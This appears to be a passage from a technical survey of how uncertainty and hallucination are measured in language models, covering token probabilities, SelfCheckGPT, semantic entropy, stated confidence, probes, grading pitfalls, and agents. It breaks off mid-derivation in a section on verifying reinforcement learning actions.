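Confidence scores for classifiers don't carry over directly to language models. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and the labels have different meanings, such as "raining" and "not raining". A language model can word the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". If a model gives each sentence a probability of 50%, it looks uncertain, even though the two sentences together give Paris a probability of 100%.

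A long answer can also be partly right. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They judged 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented. Readers can't tell from a single score for a whole passage which sentences to believe, so many methods first split the text into sentences or short claims.

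The methods differ in how much access to the model they need and in what they cost:

| Method | Access | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Asking the model | Text, or the probability of one token | One short reply |
| Probes | Internal activations and labelled examples | Almost none after training |

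### Token probabilities

A language model computes token probabilities anyway, so using them to measure uncertainty takes almost no extra computation, provided that the company running the model reveals them. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a fifty-token answer has a probability of 0.5%, but the longer answer isn't a hundred times less likely to be true.

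The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ are the tokens of the answer. Both answers in the example now get the same score, equivalent to 90% per token. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this correction relies on the assumption that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. The assumption is sometimes roughly true, but the correction has little theoretical support.

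An average can also hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose 19 of a sentence's 20 tokens each have a probability of 99%, and the other, a year of birth, has a probability of 20%. The average is equivalent to 91% per token, so the sentence scores better than one in which every token has 90%. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tried scoring a sentence by its least likely token, which here is the year.

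Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine both ideas. They use the entropy of the model's probabilities for each token. First they collect these entropies from answers known to be correct. For a new answer, they look up what share of the collected values lies at or below its average entropy $\bar h$, and what share lies at or below its highest entropy $h_{\max}$. With $\hat F_0$ for this share, the score is

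$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the two shares are 64% and 81%, the score is 0.72. A higher score means the answer is more suspect. Villani and colleagues prove that the method's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer, but their proof assumes that the entropies within an answer are independent, which they concede is not strictly true. Length still has some influence on the score because a longer answer has more chances to include one very uncertain token.

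None of these scores can separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The" as the first word of an answer only because both are natural ways to begin. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's largest model at the time was well calibrated on many such questions. Its calibration got much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Further training to produce answers that people prefer also worsened calibration, though setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this.

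### Agreement among sampled answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Manakul and colleagues turned this into a method called SelfCheckGPT, which needs nothing but text:

1. The model writes the passage the user will read.
2. It writes 20 more passages in reply to the same prompt, with more randomness.
3. For each sentence of the first passage, a language model judges whether each of the 20 others supports it. Support counts as 0, lack of support as 1, and an unclear verdict as 0.5.
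4. The average is the sentence's score.

If only 5 of the 20 passages support "she was born in 1962", the sentence scores 0.75, the fraction that don't support it. The idea is that facts the model has learned tend to recur across passages, while invented details vary.

The passages had eight sentences on average, so checking each passage against 20 samples takes 20 extra passages and about 160 judgements. Manakul and colleagues found that four samples worked almost as well. Averaged over whole passages, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings when they used 20 samples, and 0.76 with four. The best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities had a correlation of 0.58. Comparing each passage with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of with samples raised the correlation to 0.86, so an outside source was better than agreement among the model's own outputs. A variant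 that needs less computation skips the judgements and flags sentences containing words that are rare in the samples. The later *SelfCheck-Eval* extends this variant by counting near-synonyms together.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed measuring how much the samples disagree in meaning. Suppose someone asks a model ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib acts on. All ten replies are worded differently, but seven name the right answer, a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, and three name a different mutant, KRAS G12D.

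If every wording counts as a separate answer, each has a share of one tenth, and the entropy is

$$-10 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32 \text{ bits}$$

This is the highest value possible with ten samples, and it would be the same if all ten replies named the right protein. To find out which replies agree, a program compares them in pairs. Two replies belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A small language model trained to recognise implication can do this. In this example it finds two groups, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. With $p(c)$ for the share of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

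$$-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c) = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

The remaining 0.88 bits reflect disagreement about the protein. If all ten replies had named KRAS G12D, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy would be zero. The method gives the same score to a model that always gives the right answer and to one that always gives the same wrong answer.

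The program can count the replies in each group using only their text. If it has access to token probabilities, it can instead add up the probabilities of the replies in each group. Generating the replies takes most of the computing time. Ten replies form 45 pairs, but the program needs to compare each new reply with only one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues report that each comparison takes less time than the main model needs to write one token.

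The score describes the question more than it describes any particular reply. It is 0.88 bits whether the reply is "KRAS G12C" or "KRAS G12D". The size of a reply's group, 70% or 30% here, is more informative about that reply.

### The experiment in *Nature*

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used five collections of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic, and took 400 test questions from each. For each question, a model wrote one answer with little randomness, which GPT-4 compared with the reference answer. The model also wrote ten answers with normal randomness, and the researchers computed the entropy from those ten.

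Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687. The language models tested are now old, and newer comparisons have followed, but the result made semantic entropy a standard method.

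Farquhar and colleagues also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a program wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Regenerating the original sentence would not have worked, because the new version might be about the person's family instead of their job. A claim's score was its average semantic entropy over the six questions. This takes 18 extra answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 21 biographies. Semantic entropy again did better than asking GPT-4 about its claims, except that one version of asking did slightly better once the most doubtful fifth of the claims were set aside.

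The program can group replies incorrectly. In one case, some replies gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program put them in different groups, so the semantic entropy was high although the replies agreed. Semantic entropy can also be high when a question has many right answers. If ten replies to "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100" are ten different composite numbers, the semantic entropy is 3.32 bits even though every reply is correct.

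Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, their term for errors that are arbitrary and so change from one sample to the next. A misconception the model learned from its training data is not arbitrary in this sense. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024).

### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model whether its answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and the answer it had just given, then asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They used the probability of "(A)" as the next token as the score and called it P(True). If token probabilities are hidden, a user can ask several times and count the replies, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4.

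Without solved examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50% and calibration was poor. With 20 examples, the largest model was fairly well calibrated. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, but this takes nearly as much computation as comparing samples.

Models judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related bias by presenting answers as either the model's or the user's. For some wrong answers, the model's confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

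Many people simply ask for a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the stated confidence $c$ as a draw from

$$\pi_\theta(c \mid x, r, a)$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer. In other words, the model produces "90%" the same way it produces any other text. Nothing in this process requires the number to match how often such answers are right.

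How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy varies a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence as percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.1875 that someone would score by guessing among four options and always stating 25%, so its stated confidence was misleading if taken at face value. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

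A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than the answer's chance of being correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Confidence stated as a percentage predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC that was typically 0.20 higher. For token probabilities, the difference was only about 0.02.

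This gap could arise even if the ratings were genuine but noisy estimates of correctness, because they would predict the choice very well if the model withheld every answer rated below some cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. A user who reads "90%" thus learns more about whether the model would give the same answer again when allowed to decline than about whether the answer is true. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the ratings.

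### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. To build one, developers let the model answer questions with known answers and record its hidden state, the list of numbers $h$ that a layer produces, usually at the last token. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

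is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. In use, this takes one multiplication per number in $h$. But only someone who can read the model's internals can use a probe, which rules out most users of commercial models.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model together with such a classifier to predict, before writing anything, whether it would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions. On tasks the model had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.61 for completing stories and 0.62 for school mathematics. Adding stories, arithmetic and programming to the training raised the AUROC for stories to 0.85.

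The same weakness appears in newer models. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal on seven collections of questions. Simple probes on hidden states were hard to beat, and they reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled examples. Their advantage shrank on collections they were not trained on, especially when the type of task also changed. Signals that compress the activations into a few summary numbers lost less performance.

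Probes can also learn to predict something other than correctness. Researchers at Oxford, whose work is described in The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. Such a probe doesn't need ten samples for each new question, and training it doesn't require known correct answers. It can at best reproduce semantic entropy, which is zero when the model makes the same mistake in every sample.

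A probe that works well may have learned only which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility, and several papers from 2026 test it by comparing probes with signals available without access to the model's internals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the question's category. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* found that hidden states raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where outside signals were already nearly perfect. After accounting for difficulty, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also found little gain across questions early in the reasoning. But hidden states could still distinguish a right from a wrong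 answer to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

### Defining uncertainty for text

These methods measure different things that are all called uncertainty, and researchers have tried to define precisely what each one measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from the theory for classifiers and identifies it as aleatoric uncertainty. This fits the method, which draws all its samples from one set of weights. The label can mislead, though, because the model's uncertainty about sotorasib comes from a gap in what it learned, and more training data could remove it.

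*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) describes a tree of random choices. The first branches are the ways a user might phrase a question, the next are the tokens the model might write, and the last are the ways a reader might interpret the result. A filter selects which part of the tree to measure, and an objective determines which paths count as the same. Semantic entropy, for example, fixes the prompt, uses only complete answers, and treats answers with the same meaning as equal.

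Suppose 60% of users ask "What is the capital of Scotland?" and 40% type "capital scotland". A model answers "Edinburgh" 95% of the time after the first prompt and 70% of the time after the second, and otherwise answers "Glasgow". Sampling with the first prompt alone gives a semantic entropy of 0.29 bits. Over both prompts, the model answers "Edinburgh" 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 85% of the time, and the entropy is 0.61 bits. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the uncertainty from how users word the question. Herbold and Lemmerich want researchers to state which one they mean. They also note that nobody has yet measured how uncertainty in prompts and answers carries over into readers' interpretations.

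Uncertainty can also be defined by how its score should behave. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, asked models for biographies of 77 invented people, such as "Albert Einstan". They require the uncertainty score to be high if the model writes the biography, low if it declines, and higher the more claims it makes. This makes sense for invented people, but for the real Einstein it would make a long, accurate biography look less reliable than a short one.

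### Where in the model to look

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by the stage of the computation they observe. The parts of each layer write updates, which add up to a hidden state. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the resulting texts have meanings. Each stage depends on the one before it, so information can be lost from one stage to the next. Most probes observe the hidden state, other methods use the token probabilities, and semantic entropy is calculated from the meanings of the texts.

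In their example, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample. The semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. For a question of opinion, the last stage was the better place to measure uncertainty, because the model spread its probability over many phrasings of one view. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best stage depends on what someone wants to know. They also distinguish uncertainty, which they define as the spread of the model's predictions, from confidence, which refers to whether an answer is correct and is the only one of the two with a ground truth.

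Kumaran examined the activations of two Gemma models to find the source of their stated confidence. The activations just after an answer predicted whether the model would later withhold it, even though no prompt had yet mentioned that option. Changing Gemma 4's activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers. The direction for withholding an answer was almost at right angles to the direction for its correctness, so one carried little information about the other.

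*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers a reason why correctness is harder to detect than refusal. The model computes whether to refuse a question, so its activations must contain some trace of the refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it anywhere. The mathematics example shows that the activations sometimes contain signs of an error even when every sample repeats it. But if a model learned a false claim from many texts that agreed, its hidden state could look the same as it does for a true claim. Finding that error would require a source outside the model, such as the Wikipedia articles that Manakul and colleagues used.

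## How well do uncertainty scores catch a language model's errors?

In recent tests on short factual questions, the best methods rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one a little over 80% of the time. On other tasks, many methods did no better than chance, and mistakes in grading the models' answers have made some of them look better than they are.

### The leading methods

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need nothing but a model's text. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four collections. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA ask for short answers, which GPT-5.1 marked, and TruthfulQA was multiple choice. Methods that rely on repeated answers used five samples. These are some of the average AUROC values:

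| Method | Replies needed | Short answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | several | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Probability list, averaged | several | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Stated percentage, averaged | several | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| SelfCheckGPT | several | 0.783 | not tested |
| Probability list | one | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy | several | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Stated percentage | one | 0.722 | 0.758 |

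For a probability list, the model names several candidate answers and divides 100% among them and "none of the above". Wang and Zhang suspect this works well because the model has to compare alternatives. A single list did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, which takes more computation. SteerConf prompts the model with the same question several times, urging it to be more or less cautious, and lowers the confidence if the answers or percentages change.

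The difference between the top two methods was too small to matter with 500 questions per collection, and the best method varied with the model and the questions. On multiple choice, the highest score was 0.858, from a method in which the model explains every option before rating its confidence. Weighing arguments for and against an answer helped little on short-answer questions, where one such method scored 0.721.

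Good discrimination didn't guarantee good calibration here either. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time with SteerConf, but its expected calibration error was 0.44 because the prompts telling it to be cautious made its confidence far too low.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, its uncertainty scores have an AUROC of 0.83, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 80 of the 100 errors, a user has to flag about 275 right answers as well. Of the remaining 645 answers, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%. That would be useful, but the user would have to set aside more than a third of the answers, most of them correct.

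### Beyond short questions

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 methods on four tasks, including methods that need token probabilities or activations. They used three old models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, because people had already marked errors in these models' answers for a collection called RAGTruth. In RAGTruth, the model works from a text in the prompt, and a claim counts as an error if the text doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. The other tasks were short questions about Wikipedia articles, long answers on Wikipedia subjects, and questions about things that don't exist, which the model should refuse to answer. These are AUROC values for Mistral:

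| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Answer length | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability counts a token's likely alternatives as a reason for doubt only if they would contradict it. It did a little better than the plain probability of the answer on two tasks, but the plain probability takes almost no extra computation. Semantic entropy's score of 0.32 on RAGTruth is worse than guessing, because answers with errors usually had lower entropy than answers without them.

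A method's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on another. For a given model, rankings on different tasks had a Kendall correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, which means two methods kept the same order about 55% of the time. Rankings varied less across models than across tasks.

The low figures for long answers may partly reflect how Agnimo and colleagues defined an error. They combined the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, so an accurate but short answer could count as bad. A score that measures doubt about facts would not necessarily detect missing facts.

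Srey and colleagues tested whether probes trained on short questions also work on single claims in longer texts. The texts covered 500 subjects, including people, cities, films and inventions. For Qwen3-8B, the best of these probes were among the strongest methods. For a Gemma and a Llama model, methods that need no training were often as good or better, and a signal that worked for one kind of subject could be close to chance for another. Even so, a probe needs only one answer, while semantic entropy used five samples in this test.

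Wang and Zhang note that most comparisons, including theirs, reuse questions from general question-answering tests. They want collections that are designed for studying uncertainty and cover more kinds of task.

### Right answers marked wrong

To calculate AUROC, someone has to decide which answers are right. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this sequence makes up a share $P$ of the answer and a share $R$ of the reference, the score is

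$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One common rule marks an answer as wrong if $F$ is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Then $P$ is 1/6, $R$ is 1 and $F$ is 0.29, so the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "The treaty was signed in 1962" and the model writes the same sentence with 1963, $F$ is 0.83, so the rule marks the answer as correct even though the year is wrong.

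Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini marked as wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases in which the two disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on typical answers.

They then re-marked the answers from earlier-style tests with GPT-4o mini. For Mistral on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on average token probability, fell from 0.852 to 0.584, while that of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC changed little for either method. Showing the models five sample answers also reduced the discrepancy for most methods, perhaps because the new answers were closer in form to the reference answers.

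These results make older comparisons hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues point out that papers define a correct answer differently and then compare their results as if they had measured the same thing. The choice of marking method also affects methods that learn from labels. Srey and colleagues found that probes separated correct answers from wrong ones better when trained on a language model's marks than when trained on marks from ROUGE.

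### Scores that track answer length

Random marking errors do limited harm. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that such errors can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any method. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers marked right are right, and a share $b$ of those marked wrong are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, then

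$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With both shares at 90%, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.74.

Marking errors are worse when they depend on the same thing as the score, because they can make a useless score look good. Suppose half of 100 answers are short and half long, and 80% are right in each group. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking rule wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, it marks 10 short answers and 30 long ones as wrong, and length appears to detect errors with an AUROC of 0.71.

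Many uncertainty scores, such as the probability of a whole answer, depend on the answer's length. Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods of estimating uncertainty with seven ways of marking answers, and had four people judge each of 450 answers. Length alone competed well with the other methods when answers were marked by the wording they shared with a reference answer, but came last when language models did the marking. The language models' marks also agreed best with people's. Santilli and colleagues recommend marking with language models, but warn that a model's marking errors could coincide with errors in the uncertainty scores it produces.

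Janiak and colleagues found that simple measures of response length can match or beat semantic entropy. One possible reason is that the researchers counted refusals as errors, and refusals may differ in length from ordinary answers.

Length can also be a real sign of error when an answer contains many claims. On RAGTruth, where people marked the errors, 27% of Llama 2 13B's shortest answers contained an error, compared with 85% of its longest. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, answers of three and 18 sentences would have these same error rates. Length was the best signal Agnimo and colleagues found for this model on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57 among answers of similar length. Length also doesn't indicate which sentence is likely to be wrong.

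### Errors that repeat

Because an error that the model repeats in every sample has a semantic entropy of zero, a right answer can at best tie with it. A tie counts as half a win, so if a share $s$ of the wrong answers repeat in this way, then

$$\text{AUROC} \leq 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

If half of a model's errors repeat, semantic entropy can't exceed 0.75, even if it separates all other errors perfectly.

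The same inequality gives an upper bound on how common repeated errors were in Wang and Zhang's tests. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.761, so on average all five samples agreed in at most 48% of the cases where the model was wrong. The true share may be much lower, because semantic entropy also misranks other errors. Some of the questions that models failed on every try in Humanity's First Exam may also be repeated errors, but the models may not have given the same wrong answer each time.

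Taking more samples helps only if some of the additional answers differ. Another approach is to compare the answer with one from a different model. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker second model provided useful extra information. The comparison can't detect an error that both models make.

### Why models guess

A model that declined to answer whenever it lacked the necessary information would leave fewer errors to catch. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. The researchers attribute such errors partly to initial training, which they show would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

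The argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs and $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are picked evenly from $E$. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The rate at which the model writes errors then satisfies

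$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The inequality holds because both kinds of mistake in judging statements lead the model to write wrong ones. If the model accepts 10% of the wrong statements, it will write them more than 10% of the time, because each has a probability above $1/|E|$. If it rejects many valid statements, a model with a small $\delta$ must still give all the statements it rejects about the same total probability as they have in the training text. When valid statements are few, they can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to wrong ones.

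A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. If $\delta$ is near zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements would write a wrong date at least about 20% of the time. Birthdays also follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

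A model can avoid this limit by answering "I don't know", since it then no longer imitates the training text and $\delta$ can be large. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. Under these rules, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining earns. Humanity's Last Exam also gives no points for declining.

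They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

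The penalty discourages an answer only when the model can tell that the answer is doubtful. A model that is 95% confident in a misconception would still answer. The theory also requires a clear division between valid and wrong outputs. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as anything that can occur in the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 argument starts from a set of valid outputs instead, but someone still has to decide which outputs are valid.

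### What later training does to confidence

Initial training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model can lower its cross-entropy by correcting probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Training for preferred answers or test scores does not necessarily keep it small. Kadavath and colleagues found that such training worsened calibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

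The effect of training a model to reason is less clear. In Wang and Zhang's tests, models stated their confidence once, as a percentage, on short-answer questions. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06, while a version of Qwen3-4B not designed for long reasoning had 0.43. Much of this gap comes from the models' difference in accuracy. If both had always stated 95%, Qwen3-4B's average ECE would still have been 0.43, and GPT-5-mini's would have been 0.13. GPT-5-mini's actual percentages were therefore better calibrated than a constant 95%, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to reasoning.

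Srey and colleagues studied the effects of prompting a model to reason, rather than training it to. They found that asking for a short explanation before the answer usually made probes worse at detecting errors, though it didn't make the answers less accurate. They suspect that one-sentence explanations add stock phrases that carry little information about correctness. Longer reasoning recovered some of the loss. On difficult mathematics problems, however, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes' ability to detect errors.

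### Agents that take many steps

An agent that searches records, runs calculations and uses other programs can go wrong at any step. Suppose it takes 20 steps, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. If the false alarms are independent, the detector will interrupt 64% of the runs that contain no mistake. To interrupt fewer than 10% of them, it could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 200, and would then probably miss more real errors.

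Confidence in a late step can also be misleading when an early step was wrong. For example, an agent checking whether a patient's kidneys were damaged after a scan might use the wrong blood test as its baseline. It may then do every later calculation correctly, and be rightly confident in each one, but its conclusion can still be false.

The position paper that calls for reassessing uncertainty for language model agents adds that users often leave out information or don't fully define the task at first. It proposes measuring the uncertainty this causes separately and letting agents ask follow-up questions to reduce it. It also recommends that agents explain their uncertainty in words, because a single number doesn't show a user what is missing.

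A practical test of uncertainty scores is how much human review an agent needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a confidence score, and a rule determines which verdicts a clinician should review. The researchers choose the rule that requires the least review while meeting a reliability target on one set of cases, then check whether it also meets the target on other cases.

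GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. Reaching a target of 76% with human help required a clinician to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews for every 1,000 patients.

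## How can one tell whether a reinforcement learning agent's action is right?

Most actions of a reinforcement learning agent have no reference answer to compare them with. A diagnosis is different, because a patient either had acute kidney injury or didn't, so someone can eventually check an agent's judgment. If a self-driving car slows down before a junction, whether that was right depends on what the car does next and on what its designers chose to reward.

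### What a right action is

The usual definition relies on the action value, or Q-value. For a policy $\pi$, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. With $Q^*$ for the values under the best possible policy, an action $a$ is right if no other action $b$ has a higher value:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_b Q^*(s,b)$$

The same action can be right for one policy and wrong for another. In chess, for example, sacrificing a queen to set up a checkmate is right only for a player who will go on to find the checkmate. The agent also never observes $Q^*$, the expected return from taking an action and then acting optimally. In most training methods, its value network learns to match the immediate reward plus the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in one estimate can spread to others.

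The reward itself may be wrong. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) uses a small grid in which an agent loses one point per step and gains ten for reaching the goal. The short route runs along a cliff, where wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off and making it start again. This route averages 4.8 points, while a longer, safe route always earns 4, so the cliff route is the right choice under this reward.

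The reward includes no penalty for falling. Suppose one trip in seven ends in a fall, and the designers realise that each fall damages the robot. A penalty of six points per fall would lower the cliff route's average to about 3.9 and make the safe route the right choice. An agent's uncertainty about its values can't reveal a mistake like this, because that uncertainty concerns only the reward as the designers wrote it.

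### What tests from outside can show

An agent can learn with only black-box access to the system it controls, trying actions and observing the results without any description of how the system works. Platzer calls this both a blessing and a curse, because people also know little about the resulting policy. He writes that even for fairly tame continuous systems, black-box access allows "at most statistical guarantees".

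*The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (Platzer and Clarke, 2007) proves that a finite number of simulator readings cannot establish that a system is safe. Suppose a simulator can report a car's distance from an obstacle at any moment, and a tester checks a thousand moments and finds the distance always above zero. Between two of those moments, the distance could still have dropped to zero and risen again. Checking more moments shortens the gaps but never eliminates them.

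One additional fact can be enough. If the distance $d$ never changes faster than some known rate $b$, then for any time $t$ and the nearest tested time $t_i$,

$$|d(t) - d(t_i)| \leq b\,|t - t_i|$$

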